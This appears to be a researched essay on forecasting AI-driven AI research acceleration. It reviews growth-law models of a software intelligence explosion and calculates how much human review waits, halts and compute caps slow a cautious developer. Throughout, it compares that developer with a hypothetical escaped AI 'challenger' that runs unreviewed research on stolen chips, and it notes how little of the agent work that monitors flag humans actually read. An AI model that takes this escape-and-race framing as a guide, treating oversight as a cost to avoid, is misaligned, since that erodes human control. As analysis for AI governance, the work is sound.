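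When researchers get 2.5 times as much done, the company's research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. Kwa borrows an estimate that research speed depends on labor to the power of 0.55 and on computing to the power of 0.45. With the same chips, a 2.8-fold gain in labor makes research 1.8 times as fast, and a 2.5-fold gain makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold gain, which Kwa thought could happen within a year or so.

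In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), also at METR, works backward from the doubling to estimate how much labor has sped up. She explains that capability grows through better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Finding software improvements takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments have not increased faster than before, labor must have sped up by three squared, or nine times. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She then raises her best guess to about ten, because a company that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster.

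Cotra's figure of ten and Kwa's 2.5 describe different things. Kwa's is how much faster research goes at one moment, in the spring, counting only AI help with code. Cotra's covers all AI help in the autumn, and has to be large enough to explain a doubling in total capability growth that has already lasted for months. Cotra's figure also depends on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast as before rather than twice as fast, the same reasoning gives software progress 1.8 times as fast and labor a little over three times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

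Staff at Anthropic informally report a twelvefold gain, which seems to favor Cotra. Such reports deserve caution, since developers in a METR study last year believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were new to the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, but people are evidently poor judges of their own speed. When OpenAI asked a more concrete question, the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That implies that agents make the remaining 60% at least as productive as the whole team would be without them, a gain of about 1.7 times per person, though the trade was hypothetical.

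### How much the loop still waits for people

If a challenger took today's best models and removed all the people, its research would probably slow down. Suppose a project needs four consecutive tasks, each two to four hours long, and an agent completes each with OpenAI's 46% success rate. With nobody to notice a failure, all four would succeed about 4% of the time. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes and try again, so the real figure should be higher, but people still help this research more than they delay it. For now, skipping human review gives a challenger a small advantage at best, and only if it keeps its human researchers.

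Human attention for reviewing AI work is already scarce. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and people read only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Spending 15 minutes on each flagged record would take more than 600 full-time readers. Finished results also need checking. OpenAI published a collection of AI-generated mathematics on October 6. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI expects a surge in AI research to create a similar need for checking.

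The supply of chips also limits how fast research can go. In August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Its researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. If chips are already this busy, agents that propose ideas faster will partly lengthen the queue, and a person who takes two days to approve an experiment may not delay it if it would have spent those two days waiting for chips.

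This makes today's doubling a poor guide to a loop with no people in it. By Amdahl's law, a company that cuts the slow human share of its research from a half to a tenth raises its maximum speed from twice the old pace to ten times. Removing the last tenth removes that limit, and speed then depends on chips and on how quickly good ideas run out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details others would need to judge this finding.

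Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection covers how much of the work AI will do, not how fast the research will go. All the measurements so far also come from companies whose computing power is growing, roughly threefold a year by Kwa's figure. An escaped AI with a fixed number of stolen chips would not have that growth.

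## Modelling the research loop when nobody reviews it

If a challenger removed people from the research loop altogether, its rate of progress would depend on two opposing trends. Better software gives it more or better AI researchers on the same chips. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. Economists have modelled the same opposing trends in other kinds of research for decades. Most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving software alone, use these economists' equations.

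### The growth law

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the contest with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run a second researcher on the same chips, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling needs six papers, two researchers take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

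If the second doubling instead needs only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time the workforce doubles, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

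The standard model states this generally. Write S for software efficiency and E for research effort:

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, while a lower value means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

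When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, E grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of E makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller.

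Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to software research. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. Software efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate r from the history of human research.

The simplest case is λ = 1. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce doing that work is also twice as large.

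At r = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much work as the last, but research runs twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the total time stays below about 9.2 months, however many doublings follow. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.69 times as much work and takes about 1.35 times as long.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for endless doublings |
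|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

(The table assumes λ = 1 and a first doubling of one month.)

The last column can't describe anything real. A fixed set of chips performs a finite number of operations per second, which limits what software can achieve on it. No program could make a pocket calculator perform like an expert, for example. As software approaches the limit, r has to fall, reaching zero when further research finds no improvements. Acceleration ends earlier, when r drops below 1. The equation must therefore stop working by 9.2 months, and the useful question is how many doublings happen before then.

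Progress can be fast even as it slows. Eth and Davidson point out that at r = 0.7, with a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with today's yearly growth in AI capacity, which includes gains from new chips.

### What past research suggests about r

The best data come from image recognition, where the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields, which are less relevant to today's leading models, were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

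These estimates cover only gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson raise theirs to between 1 and 4, because researchers also improve models after the main training run and because software progress brings new abilities as well as efficiency. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without new chips. In the past, researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and try ideas that work only at a larger scale. For comparison, Davidson has estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history.

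A range of 0.5 to 2 is consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is reasonably likely if people don't prevent it, but say that nobody can be confident either way.

Chan and colleagues use a newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for one field runs from 0.38 to 2.7. If r stayed at the central values and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

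Chan and colleagues get that result by averaging the three estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, so nine doublings take 17 months. This assumption is cautious because it leaves out any immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

The value of λ is much less conservative. At 1.4, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most modellers assume it would less than double the pace. With the same r but λ = 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years. Two models with the same r can therefore differ by a factor of two in how soon the acceleration arrives.

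Chan and colleagues also give reasons to distrust r itself. Computing power and software improved together in the past, so some of the apparent software progress may have depended on more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting paper authors, which misses work in neighbouring fields. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question.

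### From full automation to a forecast

Knowing r isn't enough to work out how much progress an unreviewed loop would make in a year. Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate that progress in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

In this model, full automation means that AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This gives the company 900 times as much research labor. The number of chips for running these researchers and their experiments stays fixed.

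Because research also requires computing for experiments, Davidson and Houlden give labor and computing equal weight in research effort. In their middle case, this halves the exponent on labor from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.25, r is 1.2, as in the worked example above, but progress accelerates more slowly. Each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in that example.

The forecast depends mainly on three uncertain quantities:

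| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software improves right after full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for software to improve, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

**The initial speed-up.** Davidson and Houlden estimate that 900 times the labor initially makes software progress eight times as fast. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.8, because they get in each other's way, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. In another paper's survey, which used the same definition of full automation, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a factor of 10 when asked for the total, and 28 when asked to estimate each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 partly because earlier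 AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden begin their estimate of the returns to research with the 1.4 from image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it again, to 4, for improvements made after training. Then they lower it to 3 because computing for experiments stays fixed, to 1.7 because researchers will have no larger machines to develop new methods for, and to 1.2 because software will be closer to its limits by 2030. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, the middle estimate would be about 0.8 and progress would slow from the start, so whether the middle case accelerates depends on a judgment about that adjustment.

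A person's lifetime of learning takes brain activity equivalent to perhaps 10^24 calculations. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, so training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude. They also list ways to learn more efficiently than a brain does. The brain sees little data for its size, and giving an AI more might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better-chosen data might add a factor of 3 to 300. Copies of an AI could also share what they know directly instead of through language, for another factor of 3 to 10. The full list comes to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

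The simulation is only a few lines long. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. After an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. At each step, the program doubles the software, advances the clock, calculates how long the next doubling will take, and lowers r slightly so that it reaches zero at the limit. In the middle case, r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, after roughly two orders of magnitude of improvement, and progress slows from then on.

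Running the model many times with different values gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, which Davidson and Houlden attribute half to software and half to more computing power. With no new chips, software therefore has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one.

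That conversion makes the initial speed-up very important. If progress neither accelerated nor slowed after full automation, making three years of progress in one year would require an initial speed-up factor of at least 6, and making ten years of progress would require at least 20. Under the distribution Davidson and Houlden use, the chances of reaching those factors are about 60% and 17%, close to the simulation's 57% and 18%. Over a whole year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

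Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years of progress in four months, compared with about 21% at a constant pace. It gives a 12% chance of ten years of progress in the same time, which would be impossible at a constant pace.

Three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and six years would be a millionfold increase. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe the effect of six years of progress. A company would go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

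### The limits are guesswork

Several readers of the forecast objected to the estimate of how much room for improvement is left. One critic accepted that better data might make learning more efficient, but asked why the gain should stop at 300 times rather than 3,000 or three million. Known physics hardly narrows the range. The critic also worried that the equations and the simulation would lead people to mistake guesses for evidence.

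Davidson largely conceded the first point. The numbers came from asking people with relevant expertise what they would guess, and a wider range would be reasonable. But Davidson didn't accept that the estimates contain no information. Ten orders of magnitude would be more than any efficiency gain on record in machine learning, so r could easily fall below 1 along the way. (Another reader replied that the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.)

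Davidson also reran the simulation with the top of the range raised by six orders of magnitude. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

This uncertainty about the ceiling matters less in a race between two developers. A challenger that is a hundredfold behind in effective compute has to make up two orders of magnitude, plus whatever the incumbent gains in the meantime, and even the lowest estimate of the ceiling leaves room for six orders of magnitude. The initial speed-up and r have more influence on who gets ahead first than the ceiling does, which mostly affects how powerful the winner eventually becomes.

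Davidson is more troubled by a weakness in how the model treats data. The model includes better data under software but leaves out where that data would come from. Companies have already used much of the internet, so AI researchers would have to create new training material. Chan and colleagues expect this material to be easier to create for AI research, where a system can test a change and see whether it helped, than for a field like biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

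### How short a round can get

The equations so far treat software as improving continuously. A real research loop moves in steps, because a new model has to exist before it can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of each step the generation time and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes an early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI researchers running on them do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, entirely because each takes half as long as the one before.

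Ord proves this in general. Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so the length of a round must shrink toward zero fast enough. The gains also mustn't shrink too quickly. If every round takes at least a week, a developer completes at most 52 a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the gain per round keeps increasing, but capability can't approach infinity at a particular date.

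Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI can revise its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking method would take decades. The fast loops change only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slow loops also make progress.

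This suggests a different path from the one in the table. At first, progress grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the rounds shorten and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off near the limits of the software.

In one version of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, training has to take half as long each time the pace of software progress doubles. The developer achieves this by using some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of training a more capable model. For example, Eth and Davidson imagine a developer splitting a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency into a threefold shorter run and a tenfold gain for the model. The requirement hardly affects the simulation's results, but it assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Five halvings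 would bring a three-month run down to less than three days, and the shortening might stop at Ord's minimum before then.

Even so, the loop could still be fast. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the world would see a decade of progress every year.

Measurements may not show which path a developer is on. Under Ord's more general equations, no amount of past data can prove or rule out a coming explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached. He therefore suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

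### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Eth, Davidson and Houlden begin their models at full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what happens before then, when people and AI do research together. They look for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even without additional people, chips or other outside resources.

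That is a stricter test than the doubling METR found at Anthropic, because a useful new tool can double the speed of researchers' progress, which then stays at the new pace.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the research loop into three links: more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. They estimate the strength of each link and multiply the results. If the product is greater than 1, each pass around the loop produces a larger gain than the one before, and progress accelerates.

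They set the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the second at about 6.5, because the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure METR used, rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. For the product of the three links to reach 1, the third must be at least 0.15 (1 × 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1), which means that a one-point gain on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

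The real gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave researchers no clear advantage. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though the gain per point appears to be rising.

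This conclusion is sensitive to the first link. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year if improvements after pretraining are counted. With that number, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and a 9% gain would exceed it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. The data don't yet show whether the companies are above or below the threshold.

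Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could improve very quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at tasks where success is hard to measure. Such a challenger might outpace the incumbent in research and still be no better at hiding, negotiating or running a supply chain.

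They also show that an acceleration can stall for the reason behind Amdahl's law. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing in a training run, it can at most halve the computing the run needs. An early burst of progress in a loop without people could therefore end long before the software reached any physical limit.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

Researchers who estimate how much waiting periods delay AI development usually want to know how many days the periods add before AI reaches a particular level. This requires a model with named milestones, and several researchers use the one from the AI Futures Project.

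AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts both when AI will automate research and how quickly it will advance afterward, a stage that AI researchers call takeoff. The main milestones are:

- An Automated Coder can do all the coding at an AI company. People may still be better at research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do the rest of the research as well. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, this meant matching the best human researcher while running faster and in many copies.
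- Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task.

Davidson and Houlden define full automation closer to the first milestone, with AI researchers that are numerous and fast but only as good as the people they replace. The distinction greatly affects the expected speed of progress. The work behind *AI 2027* estimated that AI matching the best human coders would make software progress five times as fast, while a superhuman researcher would make it 417 times as fast.

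The older *AI 2027* forecast relied less on r. It combined estimates of how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI and how much AI would shorten the work. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their own model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the middle *AI 2027* forecast. The newer AI Futures model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point.

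In the second phase of the newer model, AI with superhuman research taste speeds up research further. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and engineering as a single skill, so it predicts when automation will arrive but does not model takeoff. It also criticizes the AI Futures model for depending too much on one uncertain number, which determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

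This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the year a milestone will be reached. It matters less for comparing a developer that reviews its research with one that doesn't, since both could start the comparison at the same milestone. That comparison depends on how long a given delay is relative to the time between milestones.

### Where people appear in these models

Davidson and Houlden explicitly rule out human review, with no pauses for people to understand what the AI has done, make sure it is safe, or consider legal risks. Eth and Davidson likewise assume that social reactions don't slow progress, though they describe a possible exception in which people tighten the rules when AI seems to be moving too fast and relax them when it seems too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during COVID. Progress could then stay near a constant exponential rate, but their equations don't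 include this.

The 2026 papers discuss limits on the pace of research without calculating their effects. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period, but they leave this cap out of their calculation. Cunningham and colleagues come closer, because their model includes human labor as an input and a shortage of it can weaken the loop. But the people in that model do research, and nobody has to wait for their approval. Ord mentions enforced pauses and human control as possible restrictions but does not model them. A waiting period could easily be added to his model as a minimum length for each round.

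For the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland and Dean have gone on to compare progress with and without waiting periods and compute caps.

The other forecasts therefore describe a challenger better than they describe a cautious incumbent. However, they overstate the challenger's resources, because Davidson and Houlden's loop runs inside an established AI company on its chips, while an escaped AI would have to find its own.

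## Calculating how much delay review adds

A forecast of an unreviewed loop can be adapted to the incumbent by adding the time the incumbent's AI spends waiting for people. Review can impose either a halt or a waiting period. During a halt, all progress stops while people examine the latest results, so every round takes longer. During a waiting period, research continues with the previous model, and the developer loses only the advantage the new model would have given it. A halt slows the developer far more, and part of the dispute over short waits comes from treating a waiting period as a halt.

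### When everything stops

Suppose a round of research takes T days of machine work and R days of review, and nothing else happens during the review. The slowdown factor, or how many times longer the developer takes to get from one capability level to another, is:

slowdown factor = (T + R) / T

With ten days of review, a round that needs 30 days of machine work takes 40 days, a slowdown factor of 1.33. If better AI cuts the machine work to three days, the round takes 13 days and the factor is 4.3. If the machine work takes 0.3 days, or about seven hours, the factor is 34. The factor rises because review still takes ten days, and a challenger can do much more in that time as AI improves.

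The delay in days is the number of rounds multiplied by R. Ten rounds with ten days of review each delay the incumbent by 100 days, whether the machine work takes 300 days or three. But a challenger that needs only three days for all ten rounds finishes them while the incumbent is still reviewing its first.

The result depends on what counts as a round, which the developer can partly choose. If people review every tenth improvement instead of every one, reviewing ten improvements takes ten days instead of 100, but the reviewers then have ten changes to understand at once. The factor stays constant only if review speeds up along with research, for example if reviewers always need one day for every three days of machine work.

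Few of the proposed rules would halt everything. A developer waiting for approval of a large training run can keep doing small experiments, and an agent waiting for permission to run one test doesn't hold up the others. For rules like these, the halt formula gives an upper limit on the slowdown. Wang considers and rejects a stricter wait that would also block training of the next checkpoint, but even that would leave people free to look for better training methods.

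### When research continues with an older model

A waiting period needs a small change to the growth law for an unreviewed loop. In that law, research effort depends on today's software efficiency, S. Under a wait of w days, it depends instead on the software of w days ago:

growth rate of S(t) = c × S(t − w)^λ × S(t)^(−β)

The last term still includes today's software because, even if an older model is doing the work, the easy ideas that went into the newest model have already been used.

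At any level of software, the slowdown factor is therefore [S(t) / S(t − w)]^λ. If the newest software is twice as efficient as the software in use and λ is 1, the developer has half as many AI researchers as it could, and research goes half as fast.

The wait partly limits the slowdown it causes, because slower progress leaves a smaller gap between the newest model and the one in use. Suppose software would double every 30 days without review, and the wait is 60 days. If progress continued at full speed, the model in use would be two doublings behind, which would cut research to a quarter of its speed. But at that speed, software would take 120 days to double, and the model in use would be only half a doubling behind. The two effects balance when software doubles every 60 days. The model in use is then one doubling behind, so research runs at half speed, a slowdown factor of 2.

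If the pace is roughly steady, the same reasoning gives a general formula for the slowdown factor F, where D is the doubling time without review:

F × ln F = λ × ln 2 × (w / D)

| Doubling time without review | Slowdown from a 60-day halt after each doubling | Slowdown from a 60-day wait, λ = 1 | Slowdown from a 60-day wait, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 7.5 days | 9 | 4 | 2.2 |
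| 2.5 days | 25 | 8 | 3.8 |

The last column uses the value from the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's forecast, in which research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers. The wait makes the researchers less capable but doesn't affect the chips, so it slows research less than it would if research needed only researchers.

A faster loop raises the slowdown factor but reduces the days lost per doubling. With λ at 1, the wait adds 30 days to each doubling in the slowest case and 17.5 days in the fastest. A developer that wants more time for safety research therefore gets less of it per doubling when the loop is fast. For a developer worried about a challenger, the relevant measure is the factor, which rises from 2 to 8.

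The formula also implies that the total delay is at most about λ × w × ln G, where G is the total gain in software efficiency between two capability levels. For a thousandfold gain, ln G is 6.9, so a 60-day wait could add at most about 414 days if λ is 1, or 124 days if λ is 0.3. The total can exceed 60 days because the delay builds up over successive models. A model that starts work late makes its discoveries late, so the next model, which depends on them, finishes late and then has to wait as well.

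### Why a wait rules out a runaway to infinity

In the simplest version of the unreviewed loop, if returns to research are above 1, software would double infinitely many times in a finite time. Any waiting period, however short, prevents this as long as ideas get harder to find (β > 0).

To see why, multiply both sides of the growth law by β × S(t)^β. Today's software then disappears from the right-hand side:

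rate of change of S(t)^β = β × c × S(t − w)^λ

Suppose the wait is 60 days. Every model doing research during the first 60 days already existed on day 0, so there is a fixed limit to how fast S^β can rise, and S is still finite on day 60. From day 60 to day 120, the developer uses models it built during the first 60 days. These all have finite abilities, so S is finite on day 120 too. The same argument applies to each later 60-day period, so S is finite on every later date.

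(If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier. The newest software could then produce a runaway within a single wait, even with no improvement in the AI doing the research.)

This agrees with Ord's result that capability can't become infinite by a particular date if rounds have a minimum length. That isn't very reassuring, because finite growth can still be extremely fast. When r is above 1 and the gains within each wait are large, the logarithm of S grows by a factor of roughly r during every wait, so S grows faster than exponentially.

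In the earlier example, r is 1.2, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Without review, software reaches a thousandfold efficiency gain in 6.3 months, and its efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 9.2 months. With a two-month wait for review, the starting model does the research until the first new one becomes available. Software is then only about 50 times as efficient as at the start after 9.2 months, and it reaches a thousandfold gain after 14 to 15 months, a slowdown factor of about 2.3. Progress is still speeding up at that point, as software improves 2.1-fold during the third and fourth months and 3.2-fold during the thirteenth and fourteenth.

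With a two-month halt after each doubling, the same loop would take about 26 months.

A capability freeze slows progress much more than a wait, because the AI doing the research never improves. S^β then rises linearly, so each doubling of S takes 1.78 times as long as the one before. With no new chips or people, a thousandfold gain would take nearly 50 years. A real developer would buy more chips and keep its human researchers, which would shorten that time considerably. But under a freeze, the gap between the newest model and the one doing the research can keep growing, whereas a wait limits that gap to the progress the developer makes in w days.

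### The published estimates

These equations leave out the growing supply of chips and the human researchers who still do much of the work. The AI Futures Project's model includes both, and two groups have used it to estimate the effect of the waits proposed in November 2026.

Gould and Bostock found in December that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are 2.1 and 2.6 times the length of the waits. The self-limiting effect would explain the difference, since a longer wait slows progress more and so leaves less progress to lose per day of waiting. The upper limit calculated above, with λ at 0.3 and a thousandfold gain, is 124 days for the 60-day wait and 29 days for the 14-day wait. The close match for the 60-day wait is partly luck, because the Project's model has more inputs and a different endpoint. Still, the calculation helps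 explain why the delay is a few times the length of the wait and not ten times.

In the first of his two essays, Amodei suggested that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits wouldn't provide that much time. Their results for 14-day and 60-day waits allow a rough estimate of the wait needed. Between those two lengths, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The required wait is probably longer, because each extra day adds less delay as the wait grows.

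The AI Futures Project's own figures, which Lifland published the day before, are for two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which AI research is fully automated, by about two months. It would delay the later milestone, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Top-Expert-Dominating AI), by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

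These estimates assume a start in January 2027 and a wait that covers even the small improvements Amodei's clause would exempt.

The two sets of results are consistent. For a 60-day wait, Gould and Bostock's 126 days is slightly above the low end of Lifland's range, as expected for a later milestone. However, both results come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the model is right.

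Delaying a training run has much less effect. Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining at only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the postponement's length. The effect is small because research into better methods continues during the postponement, and because the postponement happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model. He thinks the model's figure is slightly too low.

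Limiting chips has the largest effect of the measures with published estimates. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that barring companies from using more than 15% of their computing to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

A rough check suggests that a one-year delay is about right if the Project's other assumptions hold. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports the Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 66% of its computing on capabilities before the cap, so a 15% limit cuts this by a factor of 4.4. By the Project's estimate, that slows progress by a factor of about 2.8. If nearly all white-collar work would otherwise become automatable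 six months after the cap begins, it would take about 17 months under the cap, a delay of 11 months.

### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland describes his delay estimates as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. The model's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone at the Project, gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, every contributor expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

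If the forecast is wrong, the slowdown factor will be wrong too, even if the delay in days is about right. A five-month delay stretches a six-month takeoff by a factor of 1.8, but an 18-month takeoff by less than 1.3. In August the Project used 18 months as its example of the time from full automation of coding to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

Changing one disputed assumption can move the forecast by more than any of the proposed waits. Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. The first is predicting whether an improvement in a small experiment will carry over to a large training run, which AI can practise because the large run shows whether the prediction was right. The second is judging whether a better score means a more useful model, which is harder to check. The Project in effect assumes that AI improves at both equally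 fast. Bodkin assumes it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, which moves the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029.

Bodkin's model also accounts for researchers' time, which the waiting-period estimates leave out. The human researchers in his model divide their time between writing code, judging experiments and overseeing agents. If a rule requires people to understand and answer for what the agents do, they have less time for research. If the developer's best researchers spent weeks of a waiting period testing the new AI model, research would slow both because they had less time for it and because they were still using an older AI model.

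Some researchers doubt that better AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends on the computing available for experiments, and AI labor isn't an input. The length of the tasks that AI can complete then grows in proportion to the growth of computing, so if computing grows half as fast, task length does too. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about algorithmic progress is contestable and rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

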